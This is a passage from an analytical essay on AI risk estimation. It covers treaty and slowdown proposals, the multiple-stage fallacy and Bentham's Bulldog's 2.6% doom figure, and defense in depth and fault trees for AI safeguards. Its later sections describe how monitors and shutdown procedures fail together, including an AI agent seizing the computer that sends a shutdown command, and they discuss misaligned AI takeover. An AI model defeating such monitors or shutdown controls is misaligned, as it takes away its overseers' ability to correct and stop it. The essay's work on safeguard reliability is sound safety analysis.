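| Power to stop outsiders | Voluntary membership | 21% |
| Chip tracking | Inspections based on tips | 20% |
| Research ban | Lower caps | 17% |
| US or Chinese participation | Nothing | 0% |
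| Action against violators | Nothing | 0% |

The figure for the research ban is too optimistic, because the lines are not really independent. If the coalition has to lower the cap instead of banning research, it must look for much smaller clusters. If that cuts the chance of detection from 0.94 to 0.7, removing the research ban leaves a 12 percent chance of success.

Other dependencies between the conditions make the plan more likely to succeed. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join once their leaders understand the danger, and leaders who understood it that well would also be more likely to punish a violation. The 0.8 probability of acting on violations should therefore be conditional on both powers having joined. It would be lower for governments as they are now.

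The 0.5 estimate for participation is optimistic. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is a much smaller concession than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers.

### Slowing down at home

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He outlines legislation under which companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block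 a model's release, or its training and use inside the company. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future models during its first 60 to 90 days.

Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators all gather evidence, and they partly back each other up. If the company misses a dangerous tendency, an outsider may still find it. But unless the company chooses to hold the model back, evidence alone won't stop it. Officials with the power to block a model, on the other hand, need evidence to use that power well. Stopping a dangerous model therefore takes

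(assessments OR tests OR evaluators reveal the danger) AND (the government blocks the model)

If each source of evidence has an illustrative 0.5 chance of revealing the danger, and the government then acts with probability 0.6, the chance of stopping the model is 0.875 × 0.6, or about 53 percent. Without the embedded evaluators, the chance drops to 45 percent. Without the government's power to block the model, stopping it depends entirely on the company. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is weak.

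The waiting period applies to every model that is much stronger than the last, so it doesn't require evidence of danger, but someone has to check that the company is really waiting. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers send an outside auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed.

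A fingerprint fixes the starting date, but it doesn't show what the company does with the model afterwards. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research, including a waiting period, requires auditors to verify how companies use their compute. Otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. The international agreement has the same weakness. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) think basic audits would be too unreliable to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

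The United States can pass legislation without China's agreement, but how far it can slow development depends on how long it can wait before China catches up. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international deal. Amodei's earlier three-step plan included coordination with China, alongside continued export controls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, so this argument adds another condition.

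A domestic slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. In their recent plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, countries coordinate before any serious domestic regulation, but they now think it may be better to start domestically and expand from there.

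### Delay as partial success

A formula of ANDs and ORs counts every outcome as either success or failure, but a halt that collapses after eight years has still delayed AI development by eight years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down to give risk prevention time to keep up, and says that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Waiting periods alone would probably cause a shorter delay than that. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei said it could become longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). In a summary of their compute proposal,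 Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 percent of a company's compute.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
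| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15 percent limit on compute for capabilities research | 1 year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, or from its model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm one another. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favor combining a compute limit, which slows research immediately, with a wait, whose benefits last longer.

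The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment researchers need extra time, and that the amount is equally likely to be anything up to 20 years. One extra year would then raise their chance of finishing in time by 5 percentage points, and ten years would raise it by 50. An agreement that lasted half as long as planned would therefore still provide half the benefit. If nobody uses the time, though, the delay only postpones the same outcome. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to build a more durable system.

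The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing down is enough. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that slowing to 50 would not remove the danger and that the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. But a slower driver is more likely to see the edge in time to brake. The comparison is therefore strongest against plans that give nobody the power to stop, or that provide no good way to see danger coming.

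A single undetected project is a more serious obstacle to partial success. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think a similar record would be a disaster for their agreement, because they consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war. On that view, the agreement could partly succeed in recruiting members and delaying development, but a single superintelligence completed in secret would undo that success.

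Even a secret project takes time, so the coalition doesn't have to find it immediately. The draft leaves existing chips in use, which preserves the benefits of current AI but lets a cheater move quickly. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Suppose each six months of searching has an independent 30 percent chance of finding the project. A project that needs one year would finish undetected with probability 0.49, while one that needs ten years would do so with probability below 0.001. But the searches may not be independent. If the project is inside a military base that no outsider can see into, ten years of searching may be little more likely to find it than one year.

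## Errors in multiplying stages, in both directions

A formula like the one for the treaty can give a badly wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct. In March 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, named a common form of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of his text on the reference website Arbital, adds the main reason to distrust such calculations: people can list stages for almost any claim, multiply their probabilities and get a small number, even if the claim is true.

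Yudkowsky names three errors that make the product of the stages' probabilities too low. People judge a late stage without fully assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat some stages as required when they aren't. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the product, even if it adds no real obstacle. A skeptic who wants a low estimate will also be tempted to list more stages.

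Yudkowsky first called this the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed story to be more probable than one of its parts, and Arbital suggests that readers who know about it may find a long list of stages especially persuasive. One commenter replied that overconfidence is a much bigger problem than excessive modesty. But the same estimate can have both problems, because someone who is too modest about each stage can end up far too confident about the product.

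### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He expected the party to try very hard to stop Trump, and he listed six stages at which the campaign might end: free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and endgame. In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that he had assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, which gives about a 1.6 percent chance of surviving all six.

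By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. At 50 percent for each of the remaining two, his chance of passing both would have been 25 percent, but bettors in prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. That implies roughly 90 percent for one stage and 80 percent for the other. Yudkowsky points out how overconfident those two figures would have sounded without a market to back them up.

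A shared cause can produce a gap of this size. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 10 percent chance in 2015 that party leaders had lost their influence over Republican voters. If they had, Trump would have a 95 percent chance of passing each stage, and if they hadn't, a 45 percent chance. Averaged over both cases, the chance of passing any single stage is 50 percent, as Silver assumed, but the chance of passing all six is 8 percent. Once Trump has passed four, the chance that the leaders have lost their influence rises from 10 to 69 percent, and the chance of passing the last two is 68 percent. Silver's estimate for each stage on its own could therefore have been correct, even though multiplying them gave the wrong overall probability.

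The markets are an imperfect test of Silver's reasoning, though, because by March they reflected much more than the four stages Trump had passed, including the size of his victories and which rivals were left. Silver also moved away from his formula as the campaign went on. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his later odds, which rose to 5 percent in September, about 7 percent in early December and 12 to 13 percent in early January. The formula would have given about 6 percent in early January, because no state had voted and at most two stages were over.

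Silver eventually concluded that he had made a mistake and not just been unlucky. A MetaFilter post, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), quotes his view that 2 or 5 percent was too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. Six stages at 70 percent each give 12 percent, so a moderate error at every stage was enough to explain the whole difference.

A simple check in August would have cast doubt on Silver's 2 percent estimate. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out that all 17 candidates faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2 percent chance, their chances would add up to only 34 percent, but one of them had to win, so the total should be 100 percent. Equal chances would have been about 6 percent each, and Trump was leading in the polls. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam also describe two kinds of dependence that Silver's figure left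 out. The qualities that win one stage help to win the others, and victory creates momentum.

Arbital uses the same race as an example of an unnecessary stage. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention, so there was no separate endgame contest. Yudkowsky originally thought that other routes weren't critical to Silver's error.

### Is multiplying itself the mistake?

"Multiple stage fallacy fallacy" is one LessWrong commenter's joking name for the belief that the chain rule of probability is false. The rule is true, so any error must come from the numbers people put into it or from leaving out other routes to the outcome.

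Yudkowsky advised against the method altogether. He cited the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, answered that he had avoided the errors on Yudkowsky's list. His estimates were conditional. For example, his figure for his cryonics organization going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He knew of no other route worth adding, since he put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, without scanning and simulating the brain, below 0.1 percent. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up.

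Kaufman did concede two points. In his first version, several "other" categories added up to a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later reduced. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and update far enough on them. A commenter showed how this could affect his estimate. Kaufman gave freezing and storage only about a 3 percent chance of going well, so if they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that somebody would develop revival technology.

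Kaufman defended the general method with the example of conversion funnels. A company estimates how many visitors to its website will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the total. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions down like this all the time. But a company can measure each conditional probability directly, such as the share of people reaching the payment page who go on to pay, while every such number for a superintelligence is a judgment about a situation that nobody has seen.

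Kaufman asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and there is still no systematic record of how such estimates turn out. A LessWrong post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), argues that these estimates are systematically too low, and its author was about 75 percent confident that its claims were largely correct. Its main reason is that people underestimate how closely the stages are related. If several things you thought unlikely have happened, you should put more trust in those who expected them. An investor who bets against the market on three different stocks and loses all three bets should hesitate before the fourth, even if the four bets rest on unrelated reasons.

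One reader of the post tried to quantify the problem. If the chance of not underestimating a stage starts at 90 percent and falls to 50 percent by the sixth, the chance of not underestimating any of the six is only 8 percent. The reader got this figure by multiplying six guessed probabilities, the same method the reader was criticizing. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that overestimating one stage can offset underestimating another.

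### Five chances to avoid doom

The best-developed dispute about AI concerns an estimate by Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he named five things that could prevent misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone. He gave each a probability, assuming that those above it in the table had failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Cases still heading for doom, out of 10,000 |
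|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 9,000 |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 2,700 |
| Further alignment methods succeed | 70% | 810 |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 324 |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 259 |

Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

or 2.6 percent. Bentham's Bulldog considers even that an insane level of risk, and wants the world to do much more about it.

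He had expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and answered in the review: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He also thought the comparison with Silver failed, because a candidate who passes three stages will very likely pass the rest. He thought it far from certain that everyone would die, even if AI is misaligned and nobody has had a warning.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that intending to condition on earlier stages doesn't guarantee doing it properly, and he finds evidence that Bentham's Bulldog didn't. Bentham's Bulldog lists training an AI's drives through rewards, and training it in many environments, as reasons to expect further alignment methods to succeed. Harms objects that this counts the same evidence twice, because the question of whether further methods would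 succeed only comes up if ordinary training of this kind has already failed. He sees the same problem in Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that an AI might be unable to win because it couldn't run the necessary experiments in secret. Harms replies that by that stage people have already failed to catch the AI or stop it, so it may not need secrecy.

Harms would combine ordinary training and further methods into a single stage with a 91 percent chance of success (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91). The total risk of doom stays at 2.6 percent, but the optimism is easier to see. Someone who gives 70 percent to each separately might hesitate to say 91 percent when asked whether alignment will work at all. If they answered 70 percent again, the risk of doom would be 8.6 percent.

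Harms also thinks the 60 percent for a shutdown combines five requirements. The AI must do something scary, people must notice, they must unite to stop it, they must win, and they must then keep a ban in place more or less permanently. He points out that at 80 percent each, all five hold only about a third of the time, which would raise the overall risk to 4.4 percent. But his own warning about multiplying stages applies here, because people who had noticed the danger and united against it would be more likely than average to win and to enforce a ban.

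These objections matter more in combination. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment as a whole has a 70 percent chance of success, a warning leads to a shutdown a third of the time, and an AI that has got this far has only a 5 percent chance of being unable to win. The risk is then about 17 percent. These figures are not Harms's, but they show that a few plausible corrections could multiply the estimate by more than six and still leave it far below certainty. If doom requires getting past all five barriers, a probability above 90 percent means that each barrier must have, on average, about a 98 percent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky has to defend numbers like that, or show that other routes to doom make up the difference.

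Harms lists other risks. People could misuse an AI that obeys them, a single rogue system could threaten humanity even if most are aligned, and people could gradually lose control as they compete with AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog had left such risks out of the 2.6 percent, but he put catastrophe from AI by other means at about 8 percent. Harms considers anyone who puts the risk below 5 percent, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, to be overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog may well be above 5 percent when all the risks are counted.

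Harms suggests using just two stages. The first is that humanity never builds superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and the second is that things turn out fine even if it does. This avoids a mistake by Bentham's Bulldog, who counted a ban twice, once as a reason nobody might build superintelligence and again as a response to a near miss. But it also leaves out the detail that allowed Harms to find the double counting.

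Liron Shapira, who puts P(doom) at 50 percent, raised the multiple-stage objection with Bentham's Bulldog in a podcast debate, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), and remained unconvinced by the low estimate. The main objections to the 2.6 percent figure are that some of its evidence appears under two headings and that it defines doom narrowly. Calling the estimate an example of the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't settle whether it is too low.

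### The same error in favor of doom

Someone who answers "50 percent" to every question will put the chance of doom at 3 percent if the questions are about five barriers, any one of which would prevent it. If the questions are about five conditions that are all necessary for survival, the same answers give a 97 percent chance of doom. Middling probabilities can therefore support optimism or pessimism, depending on how someone sets up the problem.

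The pessimistic version of the error is to list many ways a plan could fail and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Suppose a plan has twenty independent ways to fail, each with a true probability of 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them happens is 18 percent. If an analyst thinks 1 percent is too confident and assigns 5 percent to each, the calculated chance rises to 64 percent, and at 10 percent each it is 88 percent. Each estimate looks reasonable, because 5 percent sounds cautious for any one failure.

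The other two errors also have pessimistic versions. Failures with a shared cause tend to happen together, so a plan that has avoided ten of them is probably more likely to succeed than it first seemed, and the remaining ten should get lower probabilities. Some of the listed failures may also be repairable, so they would set the plan back without ruining it.

This version is harder to catch because people rarely write it out in numbers. They may say the case for ruin is disjunctive and leave readers to imagine the total. Soares's list has no probabilities either, though he allowed for a shared cause.

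Harms gives a numerical example, though he uses it to criticize optimists. Suppose someone splits survival into a hundred separate years and decides that 99 percent sounds about right for each, including a distant one such as 2093. The total chance of ruin would then be 63 percent. But the figure for 2093 is a claim about a world that has already lived with superintelligence for decades, and such a world would probably be safer than one meeting it for the first time. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the total would be 14 percent.

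LessWrong users have debated whether a well-known argument for doom makes this mistake. The argument concerns misgeneralization, in which an AI behaves well in the situations its developers train and test it on but badly in new ones. Developers can find and fix such failures while AI systems are weaker than people, but a single failure could be fatal once the systems are stronger. Suppose two dozen things change between those two periods. Even if developers foresee three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will probably fail the first time, and they will have nothing ready for the other six.

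If the 24 changes are independent, a 90 percent chance of surviving all of them requires a 99.6 percent chance of surviving each. At 95 percent each, the chance of surviving them all is only 29 percent. The critic replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out AI image generators, which have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, and which compositions and colors people find pleasing. These problems aren't independent, because a network that generalizes well on one of them is likely to do so on the others.

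The comparison with image generators is a good objection to counting 24 separate risks, but it addresses only part of the argument. Early image generators produced bizarre pictures, and developers could improve them over many attempts because a bad picture does little harm. The argument about misgeneralization rests on the assumption that at some point there will be no second attempt. A shared ability to generalize would make the 24 successes more likely to occur together, but one flaw in that ability could also spoil many of them at once.

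The point of no return may also never come. If people keep improving their means of containing AI, a system that could have defeated them in one year might be unable to do so a few years later. But AI capabilities could also grow faster than the means of containment.

A team's record of solving earlier problems also bears on these probabilities, but it matters how the team solved them. If developers must prevent a fourth problem, having fixed three after they appeared is poor evidence that they will succeed, and having prevented all three is better evidence.

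### Checks for both kinds of estimate

These checks apply equally to a list of reasons why AI will probably be safe and a list of reasons why it probably won't.

1. **Explain the earlier results before judging the next one.** If ordinary training has failed, was it because alignment is very hard or because the developers were careless? Further methods might work in the second case and not in the first, so the estimate should depend on how likely each explanation is.
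2. **Look for ways around each stage.** For a condition, ask what could replace it. For a failure, ask whether anyone could repair it in time.
3. **Merge some stages, then split others.** The total should stay roughly the same. If two stages at 70 percent seem reasonable but one at 91 percent doesn't, at least one of those judgments is wrong.
4. **Estimate the opposite outcome separately.** The two results must add up to 100 percent. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50 percent, and also gives 50 percent each to war with Russia and war with China. Unless that person expects to fight both or neither, the chance of some war must be higher than 50 percent. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI drew the multiple-stage objection, added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative form.
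5. **Use extreme probabilities where the evidence supports them.** If every figure falls between 50 and 90 percent, the number of stages may be deciding the answer.
6. **Write down in advance what would count as passing a stage.** Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the smallest warning he had in mind might be the first murder by an AI or a long-running criminal enterprise. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was neither, so the lack of a worldwide ban since then says little about his 60 percent.

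## Redundant safeguards and defense in depth

Bentham's Bulldog estimated a low risk of doom because any one of five barriers would be enough to prevent it. Engineers apply the same principle to nuclear plants, stacking redundant safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. They call this *defense in depth*, and AI companies have adopted both the term and the idea.

### From trenches to reactors

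In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the First World War, when armies dug deep systems of connected trenches instead of relying on a single front line that an attacker could break through. In the 1940s, engineers at the Hanford plutonium reactors in Washington State spoke of "lines of defense" against a radiation disaster. These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. In a 1957 report quoted by the NRC (2016), its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that a ruined reactor core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached".

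The standard nuclear version now has five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe them in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996):

1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Safety systems handle the accidents that the designers planned for.
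4. Staff limit the damage from more severe accidents.
5. Emergency services protect people outside the plant if radioactive material escapes.

The agency's method for checking plants, which it updated in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), still uses five levels.

The advisers call the independence of the levels a key element and name events that could defeat several levels at once. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also knock out the equipment for dealing with it, so designers keep redundant safety systems physically apart. For some events, such as a sudden failure of the pressure vessel around the reactor core, independent levels may not be feasible. Designers then rely on better materials, regular inspections and wider safety margins. The advisers also warn operators that having several levels does not justify running a plant with one of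 them missing.

### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defense in depth comes from *Human error*, in which the psychologist James Reason (2000) compared each layer of defense to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the layer's weaknesses, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

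The Swiss cheese model grew out of research on major accidents of the 1980s, such as Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when investigators were starting to look beyond the operator's last mistake to the organization behind it. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the first version to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and James Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who ran Australia's air safety bureau, suggested the Swiss cheese image a few years later.

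Reason gives two sources of holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses left by designers and managers, such as unreliable alarms or too few staff, which can stay hidden for years. Either can open holes in several slices at once. At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, and understaffing can weaken every layer that depends on people.

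The famous drawing doesn't show this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, objected that the model assumes the barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics have looked only at the simplified drawing from 2000. A 1993 version has a separate arrow showing that managers' decisions directly affect the barriers. Leveson's objection therefore applies better to the well-known drawing than to Reason's theory as a whole.

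People also interpret the picture differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 volunteers, mostly health-care quality specialists, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make the system safer, with several answers allowed, 89 percent chose plugging a hole, but only 32 percent chose adding a slice, the main idea of defense in depth.

### How AI developers use the idea

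OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* cites aerospace and nuclear power as examples, and describes layers that would all have to fail for an incident to happen. The layers include training models to hold safety values and resist attacks, monitoring them after release, and information security. By July 2026 OpenAI had paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and rebuilt its safety system around defense in depth. Additions included monitoring of a model's whole sequence of actions.

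*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for two lines of defense against misaligned AI. The first is to train models to pursue the intended goals. The second, in case that training fails, is to restrict what a model can reach and monitor what it does, as an employer might with an employee nobody fully trusts. Against people who misuse AI, the plan combines training models to refuse harmful requests with monitoring and limits on access.

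Bengio and colleagues extend defense in depth beyond the developer, for example to controls on the materials for a biological attack. They compare it to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together greatly reduce the risk. They expect it to help less with systemic risks, which come from the spread of AI through society rather than from a particular accident or attack. Their definition requires the layers to be independent, so having several measures isn't enough to meet it.

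### A test for redundancy

A safeguard is redundant if it would prevent the harm even after every other safeguard had failed. DeepMind's two lines of defense are designed to meet this standard. If training fails to give the model the right goals, restrictions and monitoring should contain it, and if training succeeds, the model won't try to cause harm even when the restrictions and monitoring fail.

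A monitor that detects dangerous behavior and a procedure for shutting the system down form a single layer of defense, because neither prevents harm alone. Detection stops nothing without a response, and nobody will start the shutdown without a reason to. If each works with probability 0.9, independently of the other, the layer works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Counting them as redundant would give 0.99, which underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of 19. Adding a second independent monitor, equally reliable, raises the probability only to 0.891, and no number of monitors can raise it above 0.9, because they all depend on the same shutdown procedure.

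In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire argues that the physical barriers around a nuclear site are also not independent layers, because they only detect or delay intruders and somebody still has to respond. Shah and colleagues avoid counting detection as a separate layer against AI misuse, since they define monitoring as both detecting an attempt and responding in time to prevent severe harm.

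The result of the test can depend on the threat. A monitor on a company's own service may catch a customer who wants help with a weapon, but it can't detect misuse by a thief who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Protection against theft doesn't stop the customer, so keeping dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them requires both measures. OpenAI's description of layers that must all fail is therefore accurate only for threats that every layer covers.

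Whether a safeguard counts as a backup can also depend on which harm people want to prevent. Emergency services, the fifth level of defense in depth at nuclear plants, can't stop a reactor from releasing radioactive material, but they may keep the release from killing anyone.

A safeguard must also work in the conditions that other failures create. The IAEA's advisers put prevention first partly because a plant generally performs worse once it has left normal operation, which makes later measures less predictable. Similarly, a shutdown command that works in every drill may fail after an AI agent has taken over the computer that sends it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that a safeguard works when everything else has already failed.

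An approval rule can provide redundancy even when it requires everyone to agree. Suppose a company may release a model only if all three of its reviewers approve. A single veto stops the release, so only one reviewer has to notice a danger. If each reviewer independently misses a danger 30 percent of the time, all three miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If any one reviewer could approve the release, a dangerous model would get out 66 percent of the time. Requiring all three approvals also blocks some safe models. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 percent of safe models, the company can't release 27 percent of them.

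Requiring unanimity weakens protection when the vote is on whether to take a protective step. In MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council must agree unanimously to a challenge inspection, so one member can block it. A reviewer's veto must also be final, because if managers can overrule it, stopping a dangerous model requires both the reviewer to object and the managers to accept the objection.

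### Minimal cut sets

In a large system, engineers look for hidden dependence with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the harm and works back to the failures that could cause it. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*. Branches meet at AND gates, where every failure below must happen for the event above to occur, or at OR gates, where one is enough.

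A *cut set* is a set of failures that cause the harm if they all happen. It is *minimal* if no smaller part of the set would be enough to cause the harm. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, an entry in AIChE's chemical engineering glossary, includes human failures as well as technical ones.

Suppose two safeguards watch an AI agent that works on a company's computers. A filter checks each command and blocks dangerous ones. A monitor reviews whole sessions and can stop them in time. They look redundant, but both receive the agent's commands through the same logging software. A dangerous command then causes harm if

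(the filter misjudges it OR the software drops it) AND (the monitor misjudges it OR the software drops it)

If the logging software drops the command, both halves of the formula are true. Otherwise, the filter and the monitor must both misjudge it. The minimal cut sets are therefore:

- {the software drops the command}
- {the filter misjudges it, the monitor misjudges it}

A dropped command and a filter misjudgment together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the dropped command alone is enough to cause the failure.

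Suppose the filter and the monitor each misjudge 10 percent of dangerous commands, the software drops 2 percent, and these three kinds of failure are independent. Each safeguard then fails 11.8 percent of the time, and multiplying the two figures gives a 1.4 percent chance of harm. The correct figure is more than twice as high:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0298

Two-thirds of that risk comes from the logging software. Adding a third safeguard that misjudges 10 percent of commands and uses the same software lowers the risk only to 2.1 percent. If the third safeguard has its own, equally reliable software, the risk falls to 0.35 percent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for AI systems that predict the effects of actions, similarly recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component can't defeat them all.

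Cut sets also distinguish the earlier cases. A plan that needs both a monitor and a shutdown procedure has two minimal cut sets, each containing one failure. When three reviewers can each veto, the only minimal cut set contains a mistake by all three.

### When the same situations are hard for every safeguard

A fault tree shows a shared component only if the analyst knows about it. Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component, because the same situations are difficult for all of them.

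Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three fail in 0.1 percent of cases. Now suppose that 10 percent of situations are hard, and that each safeguard fails in 80 percent of those. To fail 10 percent of the time overall, it must fail in about 2.2 percent of the easier situations. If the failures are independent within each kind of situation, the probability that all three fail is

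0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.022³ = 0.051

The chance that all the safeguards fail is 5.1 percent, about 50 times what it would be if they failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from hard situations. Once one safeguard has failed, the chance that the situation is hard rises from 10 to 80 percent, and the chance that the next safeguard fails rises from 10 to 64 percent.

Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each still fails 10 percent of the time. Tests that contained only easy situations would be even more misleading, because each safeguard would fail only 2.2 percent of the time. Anyone who multiplied those rates would expect all three to fail together about once in 90,000 cases.

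Adding more safeguards with the same weakness reduces risk only slowly. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and in 10 percent of cases if they always fail together. In the example with hard situations, ten safeguards all fail about 1 percent of the time. Engineers use common-cause models to estimate where a real system lies between these extremes.

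### Why correlation helps some plans and hurts others

The effect of the hard situations is easier to see in the full range of outcomes. Out of 1,000 situations, the three safeguards fail as follows:

| Safeguards that fail | Independent failures | 10 percent of situations are hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 842 |
| One | 243 | 67 |
| Two | 27 | 40 |
| All three | 1 | 51 |

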